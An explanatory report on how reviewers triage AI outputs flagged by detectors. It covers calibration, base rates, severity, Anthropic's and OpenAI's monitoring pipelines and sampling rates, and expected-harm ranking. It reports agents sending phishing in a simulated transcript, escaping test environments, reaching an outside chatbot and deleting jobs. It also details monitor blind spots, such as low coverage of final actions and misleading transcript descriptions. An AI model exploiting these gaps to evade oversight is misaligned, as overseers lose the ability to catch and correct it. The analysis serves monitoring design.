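# Ranking flagged AI outputs by detector confidence: what it misses and how sampling can find it

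## What does a detector's confidence score tell a reviewer?

AI developers, social-media companies, security teams and tax authorities all have more activity to monitor than their staff can review, so they use detectors in much the same way. A detector is any rule or model that scores how likely an item is to be a failure or a violation. It scores every item and flags those with high enough scores, meaning that they may need review. People then read some of the flagged items, and deciding which to read first, later or never is called triage.

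The simplest rule, confidence-first triage, is to sort the flags by the detector's score and read from the top until time runs out. Microsoft described a queue of this kind when it added a Confidence Score to Azure Security Center, a tool that monitors customers' cloud computers. The tool sorts alerts by this score, which runs from 1 to 100 and represents confidence that an alert is a real threat. Microsoft's reason was that security teams get more alerts than they can investigate, so they ignore some. Whether this is a good order depends on what the score means.

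### One transcript, from monitor to decision

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, calling tools such as email or a web browser and reading the results. A transcript is the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated transcript in which a user splits a criminal job into harmless-looking requests. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then receives passwords, logs in with them, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

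A monitor, which is a detector that is itself an AI model, reads this transcript as it grows. In Pramod and colleagues' set-up, the monitor rates the agent's behaviour for suspicion from 1 to 10 several times, and the average rating is the confidence score. Suppose the draft scores 4 and the sending scores 8, and the operator has set the threshold, the score at which the monitor raises a flag, at 7. The monitor then flags the transcript at message 25, and the transcript joins the queue with a score of 8, behind the 9s and 10s. Suppose also that the reviewers can read 200 transcripts that day, which is their review budget. If this transcript is 250th in the queue, nobody opens it, but if it is 150th, a reviewer reads it and decides whether to block the user or dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

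Operators choose the threshold and can adjust it to the number of false alarms their reviewers have time for. At a threshold of 4, the monitor in this example would have caught the phishing email as a draft, but it would also have flagged many honest emails. Recall and precision measure this tradeoff. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. If ten transcripts contain phishing and it flags seven of them, recall is 70%. Precision is the share of flags that are real failures. If those seven are among 100 flags, precision is 7%. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it usually reduces precision.

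### Why most flags are false alarms

The precision a team can hope for depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are failures. Suppose a million transcripts contain 100 failures, a base rate of 1 in 10,000, and a good detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the other transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
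| Everything else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are real, so precision is about 0.9%. A reviewer opens some 112 flagged transcripts for each failure found. The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When failures are rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is almost 1, so precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. In this example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%.

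Security researcher Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies this argument to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which surprises most people because they ignore how rare the disease is. The paper then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% are real. If it catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% are real.

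Axelsson worried about how security staff would respond to false alarms. No one had run experiments on this, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. In published tests, several detectors of the day had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the arithmetic holds for any detector that looks for something rare. He expected the problem to get worse, since computers produce more records each year and intrusions were unlikely to increase as fast.

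Benchmark results can hide the problem because benchmark builders include so many failures. Pramod and colleagues avoid measures that shift with the base rate and report recall at a false-alarm rate below 10%. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but on the million transcripts above, a 10% false-alarm rate would give reviewers almost 100,000 false flags.

Reviewers therefore need to decide which flagged transcripts to read first. At 200 transcripts a day, a team would take fifty days to read all 10,089, and if it picked among them at random, it would find fewer than two failures a day. Suppose the group with the highest detector scores contains 60 of the failures and only one in 10,000 of the harmless transcripts. The team could read that whole group, about 160 transcripts, in a day, which is a strong reason to rank by confidence.

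The other 40 failures remain lower down. Ten of them never raised a flag at all, and here the base rate flatters the detector: an unflagged transcript is harmless 99.999% of the time. A detector that flagged nothing whatever would score 99.99% on the same measure. (How a team can estimate by sampling what its queue never showed it is a later subject.)

### When 9 out of 10 is not 90%

Ranking only requires scores that put items in a useful order. But reviewers tend to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of failure, which is correct only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often failures occur. Of 100 transcripts that a calibrated detector scores at 0.7, about 70 are failures.

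Researchers usually summarize the mismatch between confidence and accuracy with expected calibration error. They sort a detector's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a detector reports 0.9 on half its items and is right on 70% of them, and reports 0.6 on the other half and is right on 60%, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.10.

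Many scores now come from asking a language model for a number. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven public collections of harmful and harmless text. Each model decided whether to flag each item and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, had calibration errors between 0.040 and 0.189. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers had larger errors, from 0.126 to 0.368. All six models were overconfident. OLMo-2-7B had the best-calibrated ratings but missed 54% of the harmful items, so a detector with a low calibration error can still miss many harmful items.

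Hu reduced the error in the internal probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with a single correction per model. The correction moves all the scores towards the middle without changing the order of the items, so a team that reads from the top down would see more accurate scores but review the same items in the same order.

These were fairly small open models, and about half of the test items were harmful. A score calibrated on that mix can be far too high in real traffic if failures are rarer there. On a half-and-half test the odds start even, so a calibrated score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, means that the evidence in the item multiplies the odds of a failure by 9. If one transcript in 10,000 is a failure, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same evidence raises the chance of a failure to only about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. That is about a thousandth of the 0.9 score, even if the detector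 was perfectly calibrated on the test. This calculation assumes that failures look the same in real traffic as in the test, and that harmless items do too, which is generous.

Miscalibrated scores do little harm to a review queue if they still rank the outputs in the right order, but sometimes they don't. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model estimated the probability that one answer was better than another, for 490 pairs. When the estimate was between 0.6 and 0.8 (0.69 on average), that answer won 46% of the time. When it was between 0.4 and 0.6 (0.43 on average), that answer won 53% of the time, so the higher estimates went with the lower win rate. With so few pairs, chance may explain some of this, and comparing answers is a different task from detecting failures.

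Coarse scales also produce ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response on a 1-to-10 scale. At least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one for that response, and ratings for good and bad responses clustered near the top of the scale. If a thousand transcripts all score 9, the scores can't rank them, and how the software breaks the tie determines which ones reviewers read.

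Guard models, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can have the same problem in an extreme form. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. This leaves its operator almost no room to adjust the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. By contrast, a guard that gave only a label, without reasoning, had a calibration error of just 4.3%. Accurate guards don't always give reliable confidence scores, though. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested, but their confidence estimates were less reliable.

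The largest models do better on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 frontier models, and two of them gave probabilities that matched the outcomes more closely than the human tester's did. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. Results were much worse on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it settled 10%. The problems it settled had more often than not received the higher estimates, so the ranking was still informative. Some of the gap may come from how the model picked the problems, because selecting items for their high scores also selects overestimates.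 The same selection occurs at the top of a review queue ranked by confidence.

### Likelihood, severity and urgency

Even if the calibration were perfect, a score of 0.9 would estimate only how likely a failure is. It would give no information about the failure's severity, which is how much harm it does or could do. An agent that invents a footnote and an agent that wipes a hospital's records may both score 0.9. Axelsson acknowledged this omission in his own model, which treats every intrusion alike and represents only whether one has happened.

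Some products use "severity" as a label for confidence. Microsoft's *Understand security alerts*, part of the Defender for Cloud documentation, says that an alert's severity depends on the product's confidence in the finding and in the malicious intent behind it, so an analyst who sorts alerts by severity is sorting them by confidence. "High" severity means a high probability that someone has compromised the machine.

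Other organisations score severity and confidence separately. The security company Secureworks gives each detection one number for the size of the potential threat and another for the chance that the detection is accurate. OPSWAT's guide *Severity and Confidence* tells analysts to use confidence only to order alerts within a severity band, so a Medium alert at 0.94 comes after a High one at 0.40. Yet OPSWAT's product drops every signal with a confidence below 0.40 before it becomes an alert, however severe the potential threat. The US standards agency, NIST, maintains a database of software flaws with severity scores from 0 to 10, and its *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that the score "is not a measure of risk".

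Urgency, which is separate from likelihood and severity, is how soon someone must act for the action to do any good. Hospitals use it in triage, and the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit (ETEK)* teaches nurses to put the most urgent clinical need first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sorts software flaws by the response they call for, on a scale from "Track", where routine updates will do, to "Act". In the phishing transcript, a reviewer who opens the flag between messages 25 and 68 can still stop the theft. An hour later the data are gone, although the likelihood and severity are the same.

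"Priority" can mean any of these, and a queue sorted by one may be in a poor order for the others. Reviewers could instead multiply likelihood by severity and sort by expected harm, but this requires a severity score for each item before anyone has read it. NIST's staff face the same problem when a company announces a flaw but withholds the details, so they assume the worst and score it 10.0.

An AI monitor that rates severity as well as suspicion has no such rule unless its operator writes one. It bases both ratings on the same reading of the transcript, so both can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an agent deletes a live database that the transcript describes as a test copy. A monitor that relies on this description will rate the deletion low on both suspicion and severity. Multiplying the two ratings then puts the transcript lower in the review queue than either rating would alone.

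## How do AI developers choose which outputs a person reads?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run monitors on the AI agents that their own staff use for coding and research, and have published figures on what those monitors flag. The process of selecting what people read is almost entirely automated. At Anthropic, software filters out one to two million transcripts for every one that a reviewer opens.

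Most of this monitoring is "offline", meaning the monitor reads a record of what the agent has already done. It can't stop the action, but it can alert staff in time to reverse the damage. It also gives them evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is watching closely.

### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors, both versions of Claude. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which consists of the agent's instructions, the files it opened and the record of its earlier steps.

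How much each monitor reads depends on where the traffic comes from, with the heaviest coverage on the most common agent scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives the same rates as the April document, according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
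|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Steps that take an action, from the most common scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

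The second monitor also reads anything that the first one flags.

These rates apply to single steps, and most transcripts have many. If Anthropic picks steps independently, the second monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one step of a ten-action transcript on a common scaffold (1 − 0.75¹⁰), but only a 2% chance in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Each prompt contains the record so far, so a single late sample can show the monitor nearly the whole transcript. Even on the common scaffolds, the end of a transcript gets less coverage than the middle. If the harmful action is the last one, no later prompt will contain it, so the monitor has a 25% chance of seeing it.

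In April this system did not cover reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for reward) or most evaluations. Anthropic monitored training separately, but for evaluations it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it missed several incidents that a later section describes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use of its frontier models. The company also added a real-time detector to its evaluations. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the detector blocks the action, ends the task and alerts staff directly. A similar detector now runs in the riskier training environments.

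The announcement gives no sampling rates for the new coverage, so the monitors could be reading every transcript or one in 5,000. The rates in the table are older because the August report describes the situation as of 15 July, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Software can read far more than this when searching for one specific thing. While investigating the evaluation incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million old transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan picked out. General monitoring is harder because the monitor has to recognise many kinds of failure, including some that nobody has listed.

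### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The report, from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, is about how far AI developers have delegated their own research, including the checking of it, to AI agents. Its figure for the flag rate, one to two transcripts in every thousand, comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposed public metrics for AI companies.

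Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it can be estimated from the flag rate. If the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week are one in a thousand, the weekly total is 100 million, and if they are two in a thousand, it is 50 million. The April document also describes filters that discard 95% of what the monitor flags before people read the rest.

| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of the stage before |
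|---|---|---|
| On the monitored platform | 50–100 million (implied) | |
| Flagged by a monitor | about 100,000 | 1–2 in 1,000 |
| Left after the filters | about 5,000, if April's figure still holds | 1 in 20 |
| Read by a person | about 50 | 1 in 100 |

Dividing 50 by 50–100 million gives 0.00005% to 0.0001%, the range that Pistillo and colleagues report. They also use a much more cautious bound of "less than 0.01%" for both companies.

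The flag rate is the least certain of these numbers. In April, Anthropic reported that one monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read and the other flagged 1%, both at least five times the later rate. The company may have changed its monitors, or it may have counted single steps in April and whole transcripts later. At a flag rate of 1%, the 100,000 flags would have come from 10 million transcripts, and people would have read only 0.0005% of them, or one in 200,000. That small share is still five to ten times Apollo's estimate.

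The figures also leave out a lot of human checking, because they count only dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Staff who give an agent a task usually check its work, and they know the mistakes it tends to make. During the training and testing of Mythos Preview, researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They found a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, keyword searches and other methods that don't rely on a model's scores, and they saw few important failures that the automated scoring had missed.

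The second stage first filters out common kinds of false alarm. A summarising tool then condenses what is left, in layers, and brings the "most concerning" actions to researchers, who read some of the transcripts in full and pass on anything serious. By the figures above, the filters keep one flag in 20, and the summariser keeps about one in 100 of those.

Anthropic has tested these later steps much less than the monitors. In one exercise, staff placed five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four of them to researchers. With only five trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The test covered only the monitor that reads prompts, and Anthropic regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real failures the new version discards. In its August report, Anthropic still said that it "did not run extensive evaluations"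 of the summarising and human review steps. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes a related criticism of what Anthropic publishes, which a later section discusses.

Triage continues after someone has read the transcript. The reader uses the company's internal chat to report strange behaviour, and staff decide how much effort to spend on it. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem, and less likely to investigate failures that are rarer and have no clear path to a major incident.

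According to the August report, people almost always read the selected transcripts within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is new. That is soon enough to learn how a model tends to behave, but often too late to stop a particular agent.

Pistillo and colleagues worry about a backlog in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 transcripts a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks. The example is less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic's monitors already raise 5,000 flags in a typical eight or nine hours and staff don't try to read them all. A good summariser might present thousands of similar flags as a single incident. But if the filters treated these flags like any others, only two or three of the 5,000 transcripts would reach a person, and staff might not realise how large the incident was.

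### OpenAI's severity levels

OpenAI described its monitoring system in a March 2026 post. Its main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time, which covered 99.9% of the traffic from internal coding agents. Most of the remainder came from custom or local set-ups. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. It reviews the conversation within about 30 minutes, assigns a severity level to what it finds and sends the more severe cases to a person. OpenAI's staff have said that other monitors, including older models, check the same transcripts, which gives some protection if one model misclassifies a case.

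OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity from tens of millions of transcripts over five months. A thousand alerts are 0.01% of ten million transcripts and 0.001% of a hundred million, which matches the range that Pistillo and colleagues give for the share sent to human review.

OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, so if someone read each of them, people at OpenAI and Anthropic read about the same number of transcripts a week. The share of agent activity that people review still appears 10 to 200 times as large at OpenAI, almost entirely because the companies' totals differ. OpenAI's figures imply between half a million and five million transcripts a week, and Anthropic's imply 50 to 100 million. OpenAI's figures are older and cover only coding agents, and the two companies may count transcripts differently. The shares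 are therefore a poor guide to which company checks its agents more carefully.

OpenAI can also act much faster than Anthropic's weekly figure for offline review would suggest. In an incident it disclosed in September 2026, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. It then took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

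If no alerts reach the top level, there may have been no failures that serious, or the monitor may have missed them or rated them as moderate. Reading the 1,000 moderate alerts could reveal cases the monitor rated too low, but not failures that raised no alert. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently. This is useful evidence, but it covers only failures visible enough for someone to notice.

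### Misuse by the public

Anthropic also monitors its customers, and it has published more about how it marks those flags for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), describes a system that uses a short added instruction to have Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after it replies. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm is involved and whether it refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

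On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even at that rate, false alarms can far outnumber real cases, so the priority score could strongly affect which conversations people read.

The 78% and 94% measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems missed would not lower either figure. Agreement is higher for high-priority cases, perhaps because the model is better at recognising serious harm, or perhaps because the classifier gives high priority to blatantly harmful conversations, which are easy to flag. If the second explanation is right, detection could be much worse for serious misuse that looks innocent.

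Anthropic then looks for patterns across conversations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) that the system groups the flags by organisation every night, and that accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. This moves persistent offenders up the queue and can expose a campaign whose individual messages look minor. Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. But a single conversation can be enough to cause harm, and ranking by repetition alone would put an account that asked one very dangerous question below an account that asked many moderately dangerous ones.

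Some customers now do this triage themselves. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a test version in which Anthropic's system flags potential misuse, but the customer keeps the prompts and responses in its own cloud storage and investigates the alerts. Each customer's security team must then decide what to read first.

### Are these queues ranked by confidence?

Anthropic's researchers get the "most concerning" actions, and OpenAI's reviewers get the cases with higher severity levels. Anthropic's misuse flags have a priority score that is separate from the judgement of whether the conversation is harmful. Neither company describes its human review as a list sorted by detector confidence, although people commonly assume that flagged outputs are sorted this way, and research set-ups such as the suspicion ratings of Pramod and colleagues encourage the assumption.

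Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* recommends severity scores to developers who want to find the most interesting failures in a large batch of transcripts. It argues that a severity scale gives more detail than a yes-or-no detection. A scale also lets the person using the monitor choose the threshold, which the builder of a yes-or-no monitor fixes in advance.

These systems use confidence mostly to decide which transcripts get ranked at all. A transcript has to look enough like a failure for the monitor to flag it, and at Anthropic it also can't look too much like a common false alarm. The remaining transcripts are then ranked by how concerning they are. OPSWAT's security product has the same structure. A severe failure with weak evidence can be filtered out before the ranking, and a better ranking won't recover it.

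In the clearest documented loss in Anthropic's pipeline, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't bring either to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this is probably because that stage emphasises "high risk pathways", such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code or copying itself out of the company's control. The company's threat model explicitly excludes honest mistakes. Yet the deletions clearly violated what users wanted, and Anthropic says it would like the pipeline to show it such cases. Ranking by severity can therefore miss serious failures too, if severity is defined too narrowly.

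Outsiders don't know some of the most important details of how the companies order outputs for review. Anthropic's April description doesn't define "most concerning" or specify whether the summariser scores each transcript, so outsiders can't tell how it would rank a likely minor failure against an unlikely disaster. OpenAI assigns alerts severity levels, but it is unclear how reviewers order alerts within a level. They could start with the newest alert or the one with the highest monitor confidence, and with hundreds of moderate alerts, this choice could determine which ones wait. It is also unclear whether anyone at Anthropic regularly reads a random sample of the roughly 95,000 flags that the filters discard each week. If 1 in 1,000 of those were a real failure, the company would be discarding about 95 failures a week, nearly twice the number of transcripts its reviewers read.

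## Why can reading the most confident flags first leave the worst failures unread?

Decades before anyone monitored AI agents, researchers in document search had more documents than a person could read and a rough estimate of how likely each one was to be relevant. Their solution was to list the documents in descending order of that probability, a rule called the probability ranking principle. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that certain assumptions justify this order and that it can fail without them. Reading the most confident flags first applies the same principle to failures, so it depends on the same assumptions.

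### The case for starting at the top

Suppose reviewers can read 500 items. The number of failures they can expect to find is the sum of those items' probabilities of being failures. If they have left out an item with a 60% chance of being a failure and included one with a 40% chance, swapping the two adds 0.2 to the expected number. Once they are reading the 500 most probable items, no swap can increase it. The same ranking works whether a team can read 50 items or 5,000.

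Sorting by probability is hard to beat for some queues, such as a spam queue in which each post does about the same small harm and takes a few seconds to check.

For the argument to hold, the probabilities must at least put the items in the right order. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a textbook chapter on the principle, calls accurate probabilities "an extremely troublesome assumption", because nobody knows beforehand which documents are relevant. The argument also assumes that every find is equally valuable, every item takes equally long to read, and the value of reading one item doesn't depend on the others.

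Robertson thought this last assumption, independence, was the main difficulty. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent repeat one mistake in 300 transcripts, and all of them score 0.95. A reviewer learns almost everything from the first few, but a confidence ranking puts all 300 ahead of a different problem that scores 0.9. Reading one item can also make others more useful to read. Once a reviewer has found one phishing email, the same account's other conversations are worth reading whatever they scored.

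Gordon and Lenk (1991), in *A utility theoretic examination of the probability ranking principle in information retrieval*, warned that picking the highest probabilities first can serve the searcher poorly if any of three conditions fails. *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?* (1992) lists the conditions: the probabilities must be calibrated, the searcher must judge each document independently, and the probabilities must be known with certainty. The third condition is easy to overlook. A detector may give 0.01 both to an item that resembles thousands in its training data and to an item unlike anything in that data. The ranking treats the two alike, although the team would learn much more from reading the unfamiliar one.

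### Weighing severity and reading time

Making failures costly to miss doesn't, by itself, change the order. The textbook section *The 1/0 loss case* starts with a simple scheme in which the system loses one point for returning an irrelevant document and one for leaving out a relevant one. The next section, *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), lets the two costs differ. If *C*₁ is the cost of missing a relevant document, *C*₀ the cost of retrieving an irrelevant one and *p* the probability of relevance, the next document should be the one with the lowest value of

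*C*₀(1 − *p*) − *C*₁*p* = *C*₀ − (*C*₀ + *C*₁)*p*.

If the costs are the same for every document, this is lowest where *p* is highest, so the order stays the same however bad a miss is. The costs affect only where it is worth stopping, which is when *p* falls to *C*₀/(*C*₀ + *C*₁). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wasted reading, any document with more than a 1% chance of being a failure is worth reading.

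The best reading order changes when some missed failures do more harm than others. In *Ranking in Principle*, Robertson and Belkin (1978) distinguished ranking documents by how relevant they are from ranking them by how likely they are to be relevant. They concluded that neither was adequate alone and that no single principle could replace both. A review team can combine the two if it scores severity on a scale where 10 means ten times as much harm as 1. Such a scale is demanding because the team has to decide, for example, how many invented footnotes are as bad as one leaked medical record.

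With such a scale, reading an item that has probability *p* and severity *s* finds *p* × *s* units of harm on average. If it takes time *c* to read, the team should read in descending order of

*p* × *s* / *c*,

the expected harm found per unit of reading time. The swapping argument works here too: moving a minute from an item with a low ratio to one with a high ratio increases the harm found. The only loss comes at the end of the budget, when the next item may not fit in the time left. Here are three invented flags:

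| Flag | Probability | Severity | Minutes to read | Expected harm | Expected harm per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented footnote | 0.90 | 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Leaked customer file | 0.30 | 10 | 60 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Deleted live database | 0.05 | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 0.25 |

Reviewers who read the most confident flags first will check the footnote first and the database last. Under the expected-harm rule, they check the database first and then the footnote, which comes before the leak because the leak takes an hour to check.

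Facebook researchers built a measure of this kind, which *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) calls "review value". It can combine a post's predicted views, its severity and the time needed to review it. The aim is to get the most review value from a fixed amount of reviewer time. But nobody knows a post's severity until someone has reviewed it, so the measure has to rely on a guess.

Multiplying by severity also makes calibration more important. Hu's correction moves scores towards the middle without changing their order, so it leaves a confidence-first queue unchanged but could rearrange an expected-harm queue. Suppose one flag scores 0.9 and has severity 1, while another scores 0.1 and has severity 5. Their expected harms are 0.9 and 0.5. If the corrected scores are 0.7 and 0.3, the expected harms become 0.7 and 1.5, and the more severe flag moves to the front.

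*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens when a platform ignores the size of the harm in choosing which posts to review first. It measures harm as the number of views a violating post gets before a reviewer removes it. One rule, which LinkedIn has used, ranks posts by the probability of a violation alone. Another, which Meta has used, multiplies this probability by the post's recent views, and a third multiplies it by the views the post is still expected to get. The researchers took the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, gave each video an invented probability of violating the rules, and let reviewers check between 1% and 20% of them. Ranking by probability alone left substantially more violating views than either of the other rules. But the researchers drew the probabilities at random,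 regardless of views, so videos with a high probability were no more likely to be widely viewed. The difference would be smaller on a platform where widely viewed violations also tend to get high probabilities.

Ranking by expected harm isn't always best either when harm builds up over time at an unknown rate. In an example from Gocmen and colleagues, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and there is time to review one item. A text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. A video does 3 units in its first period, then has an equal chance of doing no more harm or of going viral and doing 6 units in each of the next four. A new video will do 15 units of harm on average and a new text post 10, so the expected-harm rule always picks the video, even though half of the videos would have stopped doing harm on their own. A reviewer who waits one period, reviews only the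 videos that go viral and spends the remaining time on new text posts prevents 17 units per period on average, instead of 15. On the YouTube data, an algorithm based on this idea needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than the two rules that use views.

### One week's queue, with 500 readings

Suppose an AI developer's agents produce 100,000 outputs a week and its reviewers can read 500. The detector's scores divide the outputs into three groups. Every output takes the same time to read, and reviewers recognise every failure they read.

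| Group | Outputs | Failures | Chance of failure | Severity of each | Total harm | Expected harm found per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (high scores) | 600 | 420 | 70% | 1 | 420 | 0.7 |
| B (middle scores) | 4,400 | 440 | 10% | 5 | 2,200 | 0.5 |
| C (low scores) | 95,000 | 19 | 0.02% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 0.2 |

Group A is a better place to look than group C, even though group C holds about 88% of the harm. Group C's 19 failures are so thinly spread that 500 random readings would find only 0.1 of them on average, or 100 units of harm. The same number of readings in group A would find 350 failures and 350 units of harm. Here, the expected-harm rule and confidence-first triage both assign every reviewer to group A.

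Confidence-first triage gives the same order as the expected-harm rule whenever the chance of failure falls faster than severity rises. Here, the chance falls by a factor of 3,500 from A to C, from 70% to 0.02%, while severity rises by a factor of only 1,000. But the order depends on the severity scale, and few teams could say whether a failure in C is 1,000 or 4,000 times as bad as one in A. If it were 4,000 times as bad, group C would yield 0.8 per reading and should come first.

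Even with ten times its budget, enough to read all 5,000 outputs in A and B, the team would miss most of the harm. It would find 860 of the 879 failures (98%), but those account for only 12% of the harm.

Suppose that 2,000 of the outputs in C come from agents with dangerous permissions, such as deleting live data or sending money, and that these contain 15 of C's 19 failures. The chance of failure in this subgroup is 0.75%, so each reading finds 7.5 units of harm on average, more than ten times as much as a reading in group A. Each reading from the other 93,000 outputs in C finds an average of 0.04 units.

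| Where the team spends 500 readings | Failures found, on average | Harm found, on average | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 | 350 | 1.6% |
| Group B | 50 | 250 | 1.2% |
| Group C, at random | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Group C, dangerous permissions only | 3.75 | 3,750 | 17% |

The team should read the subgroup first, though 500 readings will cover only a quarter of it. Even a perfectly calibrated detector that gave each of these 2,000 outputs a score of 0.0075 would rank them below all 5,000 outputs in A and B. To find the subgroup, the team has to use information separate from the score, in this case a record of what each agent had permission to do. Unlike a severity rating from the same monitor, this record doesn't depend on the monitor's understanding of the transcript.

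The better plan would look worse on the measures many teams usually use. Reviewers would find failures in fewer than 1% of the outputs they read, down from 70%, and about four failures a week, down from 350. A manager who judged the team by either number would send the reviewers back to group A.

The team also has to find out that the subgroup is dangerous. If it read 500 random outputs from C, it would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, and might reasonably conclude that low-scoring outputs were safe. Picking the 500 from the outputs with dangerous permissions would give it about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

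### How a severe failure gets a low score

The invented numbers above put the worst failures at the bottom of the ranking. This can happen in real queues for several reasons.

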